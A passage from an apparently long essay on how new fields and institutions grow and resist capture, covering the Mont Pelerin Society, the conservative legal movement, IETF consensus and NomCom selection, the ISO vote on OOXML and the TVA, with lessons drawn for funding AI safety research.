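These cases are weak evidence that a new field should publish technical work first and be polite to neighbouring fields, though that is probably sensible advice. Muehlhauser himself says that doubts about whether the technologies could work at all may fully explain the slow growth. If nobody can yet revive a frozen body or build an assembler, advocates will have few results to publish and will naturally turn to the public. Scientists who think the claims are false will be hostile however politely the advocates behave. On this view, the technologies' doubtful feasibility led to the publicity and the quarrels as well as the slow growth. Frickel and Gross's theory cannot help to choose between this explanation and one that blames the advocates' behaviour, since it leaves out whether the ideas were any good.

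Other fields survived similar behaviour. Early press stories brought the Hastings Center about ten enquiries a day in 1971 and did it no obvious harm. Economists who moved into law told family lawyers that almost everything they said was wrong, and benefited greatly from it. Bioethicists had powerful enemies among surgeons, but they could get money from foundations and a hearing from senators without the surgeons' consent. Cryonicists, by contrast, needed cryobiologists for recruits, equipment and scientific approval. Hostility from a neighbouring field may matter mainly when that field controls something the new one can't get elsewhere.

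### How far to trust the case studies

Muehlhauser chose his cases partly because they resembled the state of AI risk research in mid-2016 and partly because good sources existed. Both criteria are reasonable, but the second favours successful fields. Historians write books about fields that changed something, and a field that held workshops for ten years and then disappeared may leave no records except conference programmes.

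Studying only successful fields can mislead. Suppose that 90 young fields hold workshops and 10 do not, and that one in ten of each group succeeds. The workshops made no difference, but a researcher who reads only about the ten successful fields will find that nine of them held workshops, and may well recommend workshops to everyone. Cryonics and nanotechnology don't fix the problem, because neither is a field that got the usual workshops, professorships and centres and failed anyway. To know how often these methods work, someone would need to count the fields that used them and failed.

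The histories have their own bias. Stevens, a critic of mainstream bioethics, points out that most accounts of its origins come from bioethicists or from social scientists who worked alongside them. People who spent their careers building a field are likely to remember their own efforts better than the luck that helped them. Muehlhauser acknowledges that his accounts of the other fields are impressionistic and that he spent less than ten hours on conservative law.

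Even a complete history can leave the role of planning unclear. The rule that federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major projects is one of the American environmental movement's most useful legal tools. The main environmental groups had almost no part in passing the 1969 law that contains it, and at first they didn't think it was very important. Its wording was vague and was nearly dropped from the bill. Activists later noticed that they could sue under it, and judges happened to read it broadly. The activists deserve credit for spotting the opportunity, but no funder could have planned it.

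Funders are better placed than historians to collect the missing evidence. A large foundation could list every young field whose researchers ask it for money this year, including the fields it declines to fund, and record the researchers' plans. In twenty years, somebody could check what became of each field.

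## How did free-market economics and conservative law become lasting movements?

In the 1980s the foundations behind the American conservative legal movement checked their own results, stopped funding much of what they had supported, and did far better afterwards. Their new approach resembled Friedrich Hayek's. Hayek, an Austrian-born economist, had argued since the 1940s that people who wanted free markets should invest in scholars and wait decades for the effect on politics. The free-market and conservative legal movements also both had rich supporters, so it is hard to tell how much of their success came from their methods.

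### Hayek's plan

In 1938, 26 intellectuals met in Paris to discuss a book by the American journalist Walter Lippmann. They wanted a modern version of liberalism, in the European sense of free markets and limited government. They set up an international committee and met again in January 1939, according to *Scaling the Heights* (Butler, 2022), a history by a former secretary of the society that Hayek later founded. Then the war ended the project. Hayek, who had been at the Paris meeting, proposed a new society in 1944.

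In *The Intellectuals and Socialism* (1949), Hayek argued that socialism had been invented by theorists, rather than beginning as a working-class movement, and spread by "secondhand dealers in ideas". He meant journalists, teachers, ministers and novelists, as well as scientists talking about things outside their own fields. He thought that once most of these people believed something, governments would eventually act on it. In his view, liberals had neglected the work of developing and spreading ideas because they had friends in power and spent their time on practical details. He wanted them to offer a "liberal Utopia" bold enough to excite clever young people, and to leave the compromises to politicians. He also warned that a liberal thinker who accepted help from businessmen would almost certainly lose the respect of the intellectuals he needed to persuade.

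Hayek still needed the businessmen's money. *Mont Pèlerin 1947* (Caldwell 2020), a sympathetic account by Hayek's biographer, follows the negotiations letter by letter. In 1945 Hayek asked the Volker Fund, a foundation in Kansas City, for $500,000 and got nothing. A year later he asked only for Americans' travel costs to a meeting in Switzerland, and the fund agreed. But in January 1947, after he had posted the invitations, the fund's president wrote that some directors had reacted violently to some of the names, and proposed a committee to screen the guests. Hayek replied with a list of eleven Americans and said the meeting would barely be worth holding without them. The fund agreed to pay for all eleven.

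In return, the fund's president asked Hayek to invite several more people. Some came, including an adviser to the fund who wanted to find out, among other things, which scholars were "sound" enough to deserve more money. Hayek had insisted that invitations go mainly to scholars and writers, so that nobody would think business was behind the conference. He also told the fund not to expect quick results.

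### The Mont Pelerin Society

Thirty-nine people met for ten days in 1947 on the mountain that gave the Mont Pelerin Society its name. They argued a good deal. The economist Ludwig von Mises, who opposed almost all government intervention, told a session on income distribution that the others were "all a bunch of socialists". At the end, everyone except one French economist signed a short declaration, the *Statement of Aims* (1947). The *Statement of Aims* promised that the society would conduct no propaganda, impose no "meticulous and hampering orthodoxy" and support no party.

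Some founders soon proposed adding a public manifesto, policy groups and a permanent staff. Hayek won the argument against them in 1950 by saying that the society's advantage lay in ideas. Members who preferred action could pursue it elsewhere. The British businessman Antony Fisher, for example, took Hayek's advice and founded the Institute of Economic Affairs, a London think tank. Several members became ministers, but none could speak for the society, which takes no votes and has no official views. Keeping political action outside the society let members keep disagreeing at its meetings, because they didn't have to agree on a policy before the meeting ended.

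New members needed an invitation, but for years the procedure was sloppy, with last-minute nominations on scraps of paper. By 1968 there were about 350 members. A working party recommended that candidates first attend a meeting as guests, and that the society favour younger people and those from countries with few members. In 1971 the board limited new members to 25 a year for five years and set up a committee to screen candidates.

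The society nearly broke up over its first succession. Hayek had looked after the ideas while Albert Hunold, a Swiss businessman, raised money and ran everything else. Hunold came to think he should control the meetings and the society's quarterly. Hayek wanted to give up the presidency in 1959, but the two obvious successors refused it. Both men stepped down in 1960, but by Butler's account the quarrel ended only when Hunold and his main ally, the next president, left the society. A new constitution in 1964 gave ordinary board members fixed terms. Milton Friedman, who became president in 1970, thought the meetings had turned into tourist attractions and suggested that the society might do better to end "in a blaze of glory", but the board decided to carry on.

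### Did the plan work?

In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment rose together, and many people concluded that governments could no longer manage the economy as John Maynard Keynes had recommended. Free-market economists had an alternative ready. Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan won elections, and Hayek and Friedman won Nobel prizes. Muehlhauser thinks this familiar story is roughly accurate but gives too little credit to luck and big business.

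Hostile historians put more weight on the business connections. Mirowski and Plehwe's *The road from Mont Pèlerin* describes the Mont Pelerin Society as a partisan "thought collective" with political and corporate allies. In American Affairs, Mirowski mocks free-market thinkers for insisting they have never won anything, despite their numbers and "astronomical sums of money". Econlib's *Quinn Slobodian and Some Unlikely Admirers of the Mont Pelerin Society*, a sympathetic reply to another critic, points out that the society had only around 400 members in the 1980s. It adds that the overwhelming majority of journalists and school teachers were still socialists at the height of Thatcher's and Reagan's power.

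If that is even half true, it is a problem for Hayek's theory. Politicians adopted many of his ideas before the secondhand dealers accepted them, so the ideas must have reached politicians by some other route, perhaps through think tanks, professional economists and business lobbies. Hayek was right that it helps to have an alternative worked out before a crisis, but his account of how it would then spread looks much weaker.

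The Volker Fund's money also helped to start law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to analyse legal rules, though the fund's president had not planned this. He had wanted an American version of Hayek's bestseller *The Road to Serfdom*, and paid for a study at the University of Chicago's law school. The book never appeared, but Aaron Director, the economist Hayek had recruited for the study, helped to found the new field, which became the first success of the conservative legal movement.

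### Why the first conservative law firms failed

The standard history is *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* by the political scientist Steven Teles, who used the private files of several of the organisations involved. Muehlhauser's summary of the book traces the conservatives' opponents to President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, which brought large numbers of left-leaning lawyers into government. Many later moved to law faculties and civil rights groups. From the 1950s, the Ford Foundation spent heavily on liberal legal organisations. By the 1960s, most idealistic law students assumed that doing good meant working for liberal causes.

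In the 1970s, businessmen alarmed by new regulations and consumer lawsuits set up their own public-interest law firms. Each firm covered a region and had close ties to local companies. These companies said they opposed government interference but generally dropped the principle when the government offered them a privilege. A firm that depended on them would have had trouble challenging that privilege in court. City Journal's *Unfinished Legal Business* says the firms never fully escaped the charge that they were "stalking horses for business interests". They also spent most of their time reacting to liberal lawsuits, and were scattered around the country while the important decisions were made in Washington.

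### The Horowitz report

In 1980 Michael Horowitz, a lawyer and former liberal Democrat, wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation that criticised nearly all of this. He thought conservatives had to offer young lawyers a moral cause and compete with liberals in the universities. He also thought they should organise by issue, move most of their work close to Washington, and depend less on business, which was undermining their consistency and moral standing. He wanted donors to stop paying for things that were easy to count, such as briefs filed in other people's cases, and to support slower intellectual work.

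The Atlantic's *The Other Memo That Started the Conservative Legal Movement* argues that Horowitz's report is the best place to start a history of the movement. Histories often start instead with a 1971 memo in which Lewis Powell, soon to be a Supreme Court justice, urged business to fight back. Several foundations followed Horowitz's recommendations and cut their support for the activities he had criticised. By the 1990s they had moved the money to newer groups, including the Center for Individual Rights (1989) and the Institute for Justice (1991). Both brought important cases to the Supreme Court and won some of them. None of the earlier firms had a comparable record, although donors had spent millions on them.

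This is better evidence than most of the history of field-building provides, because the same movement attempted the same task twice. It is still far from an experiment, since the later firms argued before friendlier judges. Reagan and George H. W. Bush appointed five Supreme Court justices between 1981 and 1991. *What Consequences Do Ideas Have*, a critical review of Teles's book, ties the movement's rise to the decline of the whole political order that the New Deal had created.

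Teles found people learning by trial and error rather than following a master plan. He saw little sign that the old organisations could reform themselves, and change came mostly from new ones. The donors backed many people at once. They judged them largely by personal acquaintance and what trusted contacts said, because the effects they wanted would take decades to appear. That may be the only practical way to judge such work, but it is also how a small circle ends up funding its friends. The conservative donors seem to have avoided this by paying for one scathing report and acting on it.

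### Professors, judges and university centres

Henry Manne, a law professor, had been teaching economics to lawyers since before Horowitz wrote. He ran several-week courses for law professors and separate courses for federal judges. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one, including 67 appeals court judges and two future Supreme Court justices, Clarence Thomas and Ruth Bader Ginsburg. Ginsburg became one of the court's leading liberals, so attendance is a poor measure of how many judges the courses won over. But a lawyer with an economic argument could now expect many judges to understand it.

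Manne also founded the first law-school centre for law and economics, and raised money for a fellowship programme that helped economists earn law degrees. Of its 33 fellows, 16 found academic jobs. The John M. Olin Foundation (which later chose to spend all its money and close) copied his centre at elite law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had programmes, other schools did not want to be left behind, and eight more got them between 1986 and 1989. From 1985 to 1989, Olin and other conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million to the field, about a hundredth of what the Hartford Foundation spent on geriatrics over some thirty years.

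The foundations paid for work inside famous universities instead of building a separate conservative college. This let them reach students who didn't already agree with them, and critics found the results harder to dismiss. The movement also had plenty of easy work to do. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, joked that he had earned tenure by telling bankruptcy lawyers that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. A movement whose first problems are very hard can't offer young academics such quick rewards.

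Teles calls law and economics the most successful intellectual movement in law of the previous thirty years. The critical review ranks it as the least important of the conservative legal movement's three parts, behind the public-interest firms and the Federalist Society. The two assessments may measure different kinds of success. Law and economics won over much of the academy, including many scholars who were not conservatives, but academic influence does not by itself determine who is appointed to the Supreme Court.

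### The Federalist Society

Conservative law students who felt out of place at mostly liberal schools founded the Federalist Society in the early 1980s. It has student chapters and groups for practising lawyers, and it organises talks, conferences and debates. Teles thinks these activities brought in recruits, gave members practice in arguing and leading, and made conservative legal ideas more respectable. He thinks they also built a network that helped members find one another for jobs, cases and research, and he suspects this was the most important effect.

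The Federalist Society's network grew because people enjoyed the meetings. Teles warns imitators against trying to build a network directly, since lawyers came mainly for the intellectual stimulation and would have been less interested in events designed to make them useful. The debates also changed members' beliefs. Over the decades, conservative lawyers moved from judicial restraint to the original intent of the Constitution's framers, and then to the original meaning of its words. If the founders had permanently committed the society to judicial restraint in 1982, it would probably have been easier to control and much less interesting to join.

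The society gave the movement a continuing supply of trained people. Somin (2009), in *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism*, considers this Teles's most important finding. Even when voters or interest groups demand a new law or legal reform, little will change without advocates, law firms and judges able and willing to carry it out.

### The society's influence since 2025

Leonard Leo, who had helped to lead the Federalist Society, was an influential adviser on judges in Donald Trump's first term as president. The Senate confirmed 234 of Trump's nominees, including three to the Supreme Court. According to the Hindustan Times' *Trump's new approach to picking judges*, Trump and Leo fell out after Leo and the society failed to embrace Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election. Trump was also angry that judges he had appointed ruled against his tariffs and his use of the National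 Guard. According to MS NOW's *Republicans confirm the first judge of Trump's second term*, his advisers had decided by his second term that the society was not loyal enough. At least six of his first nine appeals court nominees that term had worked for him or his administration.

Even so, 29 of the first 36 judges confirmed in the second term were current or former members. The society has lost much of its say over who is chosen, but the White House still chooses mostly from people who have been members. Membership may now be routine for conservative lawyers, so that figure probably overstates its influence on these judges. The society will also have fewer judges to influence. CBS News' *Trump's judicial confirmation machine shows signs of slowing compared to first-term boom* reported in March 2026 that few seats were vacant. In November the Democrats won back the Senate, which will make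 confirmations harder (Birle, 2026, *Trump's window for judicial nomination narrows after Democrats retake Senate*).

The quarrel is some evidence that the movement stayed independent of its most powerful ally. Judges with lifetime posts and settled views about the law were free to rule against the president who appointed them. The society had no such protection and lost its access to him.

### Were these ideas simply easy to fund?

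Low taxes and light regulation are good for rich people and large companies, who can pay to promote them. Muehlhauser thinks this may be the biggest reason free-market economics succeeded. If so, the meetings, fellowships and patient donors may not have mattered much, and movements without rich beneficiaries would gain little by copying these methods.

The law firms' history counts against the simplest version of this objection. The first firms were the closest to business and did worst, and the movement improved after its donors took Horowitz's advice to keep business at a distance. City Journal quotes Teles on the shift of power from the movement's "material base" to people with cultural and intellectual motives. But foundations built on industrial fortunes still funded those people. The comparison shows that money was not enough, but it can't show whether the movement would have managed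 without it, because every part of the movement had funding.

A movement can last without rich backers who stand to gain from its success. American environmentalists often obstruct large companies' projects, yet about half of 30 leading national environmental groups were founded between 1967 and 1973, and many are still at work. Foundations gave most of the early groups seed money, but the largest groups came to rely on individuals and small donors. The Sierra Club grew from 16,500 members in 1960 to 246,000 in 1985. The Ford Foundation, built on a car maker's fortune, paid for liberal lawyers who sued companies. Backers with something to gain do make it much easier to wait thirty years for results, and environmentalists had a surge of public concern to compensate for not having them.

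### A movement that may cost the richest companies money

AI companies will pay for safety research that makes their models more reliable, because customers want reliable models. They have much less reason to pay for research that finds their next model should not be released. The businessmen who funded the first conservative law firms dropped their principles when those principles threatened their interests, and there is no obvious reason to expect AI companies to behave differently. A research group that takes their money may do good work for years before its purpose conflicts with the company's interests.

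Some of the conservatives' methods don't depend on who pays. A foundation that supports AI safety could hire a knowledgeable critic to review everything it has funded, then publish the review and move its money accordingly. This would cost very little compared with the grants. Debates that might change members' minds are also cheap, and a society that takes no positions could host them between researchers from AI companies and people who want those companies shut down.

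University posts and recruitment would be harder for AI safety groups to copy. Law schools could hire the Olin Foundation's protégés at ordinary academic salaries, but AI companies can outbid universities for the people who would fill such posts. The Federalist Society could also offer ambitious members a good chance of government jobs whenever Republicans won. In AI safety, many of the best-paid jobs are at the companies, so a similar network might mostly supply their staff. AI companies could also adopt Manne's seminar format and offer regulators several weeks of excellent teaching more easily than any nonprofit could.

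The remaining option is to raise money as the environmentalists did, in small amounts from many people. To cover its $5 million budget, the hypothetical testing institute would need 50,000 members paying $100 a year. The Sierra Club had a third as many in 1960 and five times as many in 1985, so the number is not absurd. But the Sierra Club could appeal to people's love of mountains, while the institute can offer only test reports. It should probably rely on members for part of its budget and keep looking for donors who don't share advisers.

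## How do technical standards bodies prevent a takeover?

A testing institute can refuse a company's money, but a body that writes technical standards can't easily refuse the company's staff, because they understand the technology and will have to build it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has faced this problem since 1986. It writes the rules computers use to exchange data over the internet, and publishes them free in a numbered series called Requests for Comments (RFCs). It has no members, and anyone can join its mailing lists and argue. Participants are supposed to speak for themselves, not their employers. But many of them work for companies such as Cisco, Huawei and Nokia, and a small change to a standard can favour one company's products over another's.

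### The revolt of 1992

In the early 1990s the internet was running short of addresses. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a small group of senior engineers, had final approval over standards, and its chair appointed new members with the consent of the existing ones. In June 1992, after a meeting in Kobe, the board proposed to base the next version of the Internet Protocol on a design from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Many engineers in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) saw ISO as a slow and bureaucratic rival, and the board hadn't consulted them. At the IETF's meeting in Massachusetts the next month, they protested so strongly that the board backed down.

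The IETF's unofficial creed comes from a talk that David Clark, a former chair of the board, gave at that meeting. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) quotes it: "We reject: kings, presidents and voting. We believe in: rough consensus and running code." Running code means working software, which is supposed to count for more than a design on paper.

Participants then moved the final decision on standards from the board to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), whose members, called area directors, each oversee a group of related topics. A committee drawn by lot would choose the members of both the board and the IESG. The IETF survived the revolt by moving power away from its founders, many of whom continued to work there.

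The revolt shows that participants could overrule their leaders, but not that they were right about the technology. In 1994 they settled on a different design, now called IPv6, and more than thirty years later it still hasn't fully replaced the old version. (The board's choice might have done no better.)

### Deciding without votes

The chair of an IETF working group has to judge when the group has reached rough consensus. On Resnick's account, the chair should ask whether anyone can't live with a proposal, and why, rather than whether everyone likes it, because some people always prefer another one. The group then has to address each technical objection, either by changing the design or by explaining why the problem is worth accepting. If the objector is still unhappy, the chair can declare rough consensus only if the group has properly considered the objection.

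Chairs sometimes ask people in the room to hum for or against a proposal. The hum helps chairs decide where to start the discussion, and people are less likely to mistake it for a vote than they would a show of hands.

Resnick gives two examples to show how little the number of people on each side should matter. In one, a hundred people support a protocol and a handful point out that it could clog the network. If nobody answers that objection, there is no consensus. In the other, a small group of experts considers one member's clever algorithm and decides to keep an older, well-tested one. The member whose algorithm was rejected gets a hundred people to write in, mostly colleagues who have never taken part before. The chair asks each of them for a new argument and gets none, so the chair may go ahead with the older algorithm despite their objections.

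This makes it pointless to recruit supporters who have nothing to add. It also relies heavily on the chair, who has to understand the technology well enough to tell whether an objection has been answered or ignored. Resnick wrote his account partly because many chairs had begun to treat hums as votes. Chairs can disregard his document because it is only guidance, and older IETF guidance had described rough consensus as the "dominant view" of the group.

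### Appeals and a fight over encryption

Anyone who thinks a working group chair made a wrong decision can appeal, even someone outside the group. Under *The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996), the objector first talks to the chair, then goes to the area director, then to the whole IESG and finally to the IAB. The IAB can annul an IESG decision but cannot replace it. Someone who thinks the rules themselves are unfair can go to the trustees of the Internet Society, a nonprofit that supports the IETF.

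A recent dispute tested both the appeals process and the idea of rough consensus. In April 2025 the chairs of the group responsible for TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, asked whether to adopt a draft on ML-KEM, a newer encryption method designed to withstand quantum computers. The draft would let TLS use ML-KEM without an older method alongside it as insurance. Thirty people responded, and the IETF area director who later reviewed the discussion counted 23 in favour and six against. The chairs declared rough consensus.

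The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein appealed the declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft. Bernstein (2026), in *Complaint to IAB regarding a declaration of consensus*, argues that the draft creates security risks and discusses the US National Security Agency's (NSA) influence on such standards. The IESG's reply, *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025), found no process failure by the area directors. Both security area directors stood aside from that ruling. The IAB denied a later appeal. It did not find that the chairs had exceeded their discretion, according to a clarification quoted in the mailing-list thread *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*.

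By July 2026 the group was deciding whether to publish. A campaigner in the same thread urged outsiders to take part and complained that the chairs had put Bernstein's posts under moderation, which could delay them by two working days. Someone replied that the IETF doesn't exactly vote, and that public campaigns for quick "votes" from outsiders had made the chairs' job much harder. The chairs declared consensus that month.

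By Resnick's standard, the 23 to six count settles very little, because the test is whether the group answered the worry about using ML-KEM alone. The draft responds to some extent by explaining that a combined exchange stays secure if either method does, and it leaves the choice to whoever builds the software. Deciding whether that is enough takes technical judgement, and the appeal bodies were reluctant to replace the chairs' judgement with their own. Appeals therefore seem better at catching a chair who breaks the rules than one who follows them but judges badly.

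### Choosing leaders by lottery

Area directors appoint the chairs, so a company that wanted lasting control of the IETF would try to control who becomes an area director. The nominating committee is the defence against this. *IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process*, edited by Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood, sets out the committee's rules. Each year ten voting volunteers nominate one person for each of about half the seats on the IESG and the IAB. The committee's chair does not vote on candidates, and sitting leaders cannot volunteer. The IAB must confirm the choices for the IESG, and the Internet Society's trustees must confirm those for the IAB.

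Volunteers need some experience of the IETF. Under the current rules, which Duke (2023), in *Nominating Committee Eligibility*, explains, they must meet one of these conditions:

- They attended three of the last five meetings, in person or online.
- They served as a working group's chair or secretary in the past three years.
- They wrote or edited at least two RFCs in the past five years.

For the first committees, in the mid-1990s, a member of the clergy drew names on slips of paper, according to BTW Media's *The NomCom lottery and the insider pool*. The modern method lets anyone check the result. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) describes how the organisers publish a numbered list of volunteers and name some public lotteries that haven't taken place yet. When the results come in, they combine the winning numbers with a counter and put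 them through a standard scrambling formula to get a very large number. They divide this by the number of volunteers still in the pool, and the remainder plus one gives the list position of the next person chosen.

If the lottery draws came before the deadline for challenges, someone who knew the results could challenge a name on the list to change who got picked. In 2025, after participants raised concerns about timing, the committee's chair moved all the draws to after that deadline, according to the IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process* (2025).

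### How hard is it to win a majority?

Suppose that one company supplies a quarter of the volunteers and that there is no limit on how many seats it can hold. If the ten draws are independent, its chance of getting exactly *k* seats is

C(10, *k*) × 0.25^*k* × 0.75^(10 − *k*),

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* seats out of ten. This gives about 1.6% for six seats and 0.3% for seven, and the chances of eight or more are tiny. The company therefore wins a majority about 2% of the time. The real figure is slightly lower, because nobody can be drawn twice.

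A company that did this for thirty years would have about a 45% chance of winning a majority at least once. But each committee fills only half the seats, and other bodies must confirm its choices. The chance of winning majorities in two given consecutive years would be about 1 in 2,500.

Duke calculates that an attacker facing 300 ordinary volunteers would need 365 of their own for an even chance of getting six seats on the committee. He describes this as roughly 60% of the pool, though it is 55%. Six seats might not be enough, because the committee's chair sets the voting rule. Seven members make a quorum, and Duke thinks seven acting together could almost certainly get their way.

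The IETF also allows no more than two voting members from the same employer, so a single company cannot win a majority if people report their employers honestly. The company in the example would still get two seats about three-quarters of the time, but it would need two allies to win six. Duke finds that three companies working together against 300 volunteers from 300 different organisations would each need 257 volunteers for an even chance of winning six seats.

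The limit made a difference in July 2026. The IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers* (2026) shows that five of the first 13 people drawn, from a pool of 168, worked for Huawei. The chair skipped three of them. Without the limit, Huawei would have had four of the ten seats. There is no sign that Huawei was attempting a takeover. A company with many engineers at the IETF will naturally have many volunteers. In the previous year's pool of 192 volunteers, 30 gave Huawei as their employer and 20 gave Cisco, according to the IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Announcement of Eligible Volunteers* (2025).

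### Influence that the limit doesn't stop

The limit applies to each employer separately, so it does not stop several companies with a shared interest from holding a majority. Six of the ten people on the 2026 committee work for makers of network equipment: two for Huawei, and one each for Cisco, Ericsson, Nokia and ZTE. These companies compete fiercely, so they are unlikely to agree on much, but they could form a majority against a proposal that threatened all of them.

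Duke lists other ways round the limit of two seats per company. A company could pay people at other organisations to support its aims, or its volunteers could lie about where they work. Since online attendance began to count, someone can qualify by logging in to one session at each of three meetings, over at least eight months. One person might do this under several names. The main protection, according to Duke, is that a crowd of unfamiliar volunteers would be easy to notice and the IETF would have months to react. A volunteer who moves after the draw to a company that already has two seats keeps their seat.

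The easiest way for a company to gain influence is probably to do the work. It can pay engineers to write drafts, go to every meeting and answer every objection, all within the rules. It doesn't need to control the nominating committee if its staff wrote the text under discussion. This may be good for the standard, and most participants would rather have the engineers there. But it is hard to tell influence earned through good arguments from influence gained by having more people with time to argue.

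### What happened when Jon Postel died

For nearly thirty years Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, edited the RFCs. He also ran the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, which tracked internet addresses and the codes that protocols use, and he had great influence over the top level of the domain name system. US government research contracts paid for much of this, but people mostly followed his decisions because they trusted him. In January 1998 he emailed the operators of the servers that hold the master list of top-level domains and asked them to take the list from his computer instead of from the government's contractor. Eight of the twelve he needed did so. He reversed the change after US officials objected, and called it a test.

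By then, the government and many engineers wanted a proper organisation to take over the names and numbers. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) was founded on 30 September 1998, and Postel died on 16 October, aged 55. Colleagues who already knew the job carried on, and the addresses kept working. The Commerce Department formally recognised ICANN in November. Joyce Reynolds, who had helped compile the lists of assigned numbers since 1983, went on editing RFCs with another colleague, Bob Braden.

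Burja described two handovers, one of skill and one of power. The handover of skill went well because Postel's deputies had done the work for years. The handover of power was more difficult. People had accepted decisions because Postel made them, and many did not accept ICANN's. Arguments about ICANN's legitimacy went on for years, and the US government kept a supervisory role until 2016.

In 2000, the IETF protected itself with an agreement that lets either side end ICANN's work on protocol numbers with six months' notice. This seems a sensible precaution for any body that depends on a successor it doesn't control. Editing the RFC series also depends less on one person now. Under *RFC Editor Model* (Hoffman and Rossi, 2026), a working group and a separate approval board divide responsibility for policy on the series.

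By luck, ICANN had been founded 16 days before Postel died. If he had died a year earlier, his colleagues could still have kept the lists, but no organisation would have been ready to take responsibility for them.

### Bodies that count votes

Unlike the IETF, ISO decides by a vote of its members, which are national standards bodies, one for each country. Under the usual rule, a draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from countries participating in the relevant committee are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Each country decides how to reach its position, often through a committee of companies, officials and academics.

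The American member is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). It writes few standards itself, and mostly accredits other organisations that do so under its rules. Those organisations must let in anyone with a direct and material interest, give notice of their plans, reply to objections and offer an appeal. ANSI calls this due process. Its rules also require balance, which means sorting the voters into groups such as producers, users and people with a general interest. No group should normally hold a majority, or more than a third of the votes on a safety standard. By that test, the IETF's 2026 nominating committee would have failed, with six of its ten members from equipment makers. (The committee chooses people and doesn't write standards, so ANSI's rules wouldn't apply to it anyway.)

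Formal votes make it harder for a chair to ignore the majority, but they also give each side a reason to bring in extra voters, which Resnick's approach is designed to avoid.

### The fight over Microsoft's document format

In 2006 ISO approved OpenDocument, an office file format supported by IBM and Sun Microsystems. Microsoft wanted the same status for its own format, Office Open XML (OOXML), partly because some governments preferred to buy software that used official standards. Ecma International, an industry association, approved OOXML that December and submitted it to ISO for fast-track approval. National bodies had five months to study some 6,000 pages before they voted.

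In Sweden, more than twenty companies joined the national committee just before its vote in August 2007. Most were Microsoft partners, and the committee voted in favour. Microsoft later admitted that an employee had offered partners marketing support for joining and voting yes, and called this a mistake. The Swedish institute cancelled the result, but its stated reason was only that one participant had voted more than once. Sweden abstained.

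Internationally, about ten countries also took up full voting rights in the responsible committee shortly before the ballot closed, and most of them voted for OOXML. The proposal still failed in September 2007. Only 53% of participating countries supported it, short of the required two-thirds, and 26% of all votes were against it. Some new members of the document formats subcommittee then stopped voting. Ballots there counted only if half of the full members replied, so the subcommittee's unrelated work stalled for months.

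In February 2008, delegates met in Geneva for five days to consider about a thousand responses to the countries' comments. They had time to discuss only a small part and settled most of the rest in a single bulk ballot. Countries could then change their votes, and OOXML passed with 75% support and 14% against. South Africa, Brazil, India and Venezuela appealed. The heads of ISO and its partner organisation recommended rejecting the appeals, and their management boards did so that August. In Norway, the standards institute had voted for OOXML although most of its committee opposed it, and 13 of the 23 committee members then resigned.

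This doesn't prove that OOXML was a bad standard or that all of Microsoft's supporters voted for money. IBM lobbied hard on the other side, and the months of argument improved the text. But the rules let organisations with little previous interest in document formats join late and vote on equal terms with people who had studied the problem for years. A committee using Resnick's approach could have asked the Swedish newcomers for their arguments. A voting committee could require members to take part for several months before voting, much as the IETF does with volunteers for its nominating committee.

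The reforms afterwards were modest. The ISO subcommittee took over maintaining OOXML from Ecma. In 2010 the committee that had handled the fast-track vote replaced most of its own rules with the procedures other ISO committees use. Countries still cast the votes, so a company with partners in many countries can still seek support in each of them.

### What the safeguards cost

Careful procedures are slow. Bradner deliberately sets no fixed time limit for deciding an IETF appeal, because the process is designed to favor agreement over speed. The ML-KEM draft took more than a year to go from the first disputed decision to a declared consensus on publication. That may be reasonable for encryption that people will use for decades, but a committee that took as long over an AI test could approve it after the models it was written for had gone out of use.

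Appeals also take up volunteers' time, and the leaders have started to limit which ones they will hear. IESG (2025) rules now exclude any appeal that makes legal claims or breaks the conduct policy. The IAB (2026) will not process appeals that are "egregiously verbose". Some limit seems necessary, or one determined person could keep a group busy for years. But these rules let the people who hear complaints reject some without considering their substance, although the IESG allows appeals against its refusal to process one.

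Taking part can be expensive too. Duke notes that before online attendance counted, qualifying for the nominating committee required three trips of about five days each. People can now attend without paying fares, but participating still takes hours of work. In a 2021 IETF survey reported by BTW Media, 30% of respondents said their job required them to participate, and only a third of the time people spent on the IETF was their own. Serving on the nominating committee takes additional months.

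A large company can treat all this as an ordinary business cost. On the 2025 figures, Huawei had more than an 80% chance of getting at least one seat on the nominating committee, while an independent engineer who volunteered had about a 5% chance. That difference comes from who can afford to be in the pool, so a limit on seats cannot do much about it. Paying independent experts for their time as well as their travel would help more, as long as the money came from someone other than the companies they were meant to balance.

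## What counts as capture, and how can it be shown?

To show capture, an accuser needs evidence of what a company did with its influence and what changed as a result. Someone who distrusted Huawei could have called its run of names in the IETF's 2026 draw a takeover, but the names alone showed neither. Scholars have disagreed since the 1940s about what evidence of capture should look like.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority's local allies

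Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop a poor region of the South. The sociologist Philip Selznick studied it during the Second World War and published *TVA and the Grass Roots* in 1949. The TVA needed local allies against powerful enemies, including private electricity companies, so it ran its farm programme through the region's agricultural colleges. These colleges were close to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby that mainly served better-off farmers. Selznick called this co-optation, which means bringing outsiders into an organisation's decision-making to ward off a threat to it.

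The TVA got the support it wanted for its electricity programme. In exchange, the colleges' allies inside the agency gained influence over much of its other work. They opposed other federal agencies that were trying to help poor tenant farmers, and they helped reverse a policy of keeping a strip of public land around the reservoirs.

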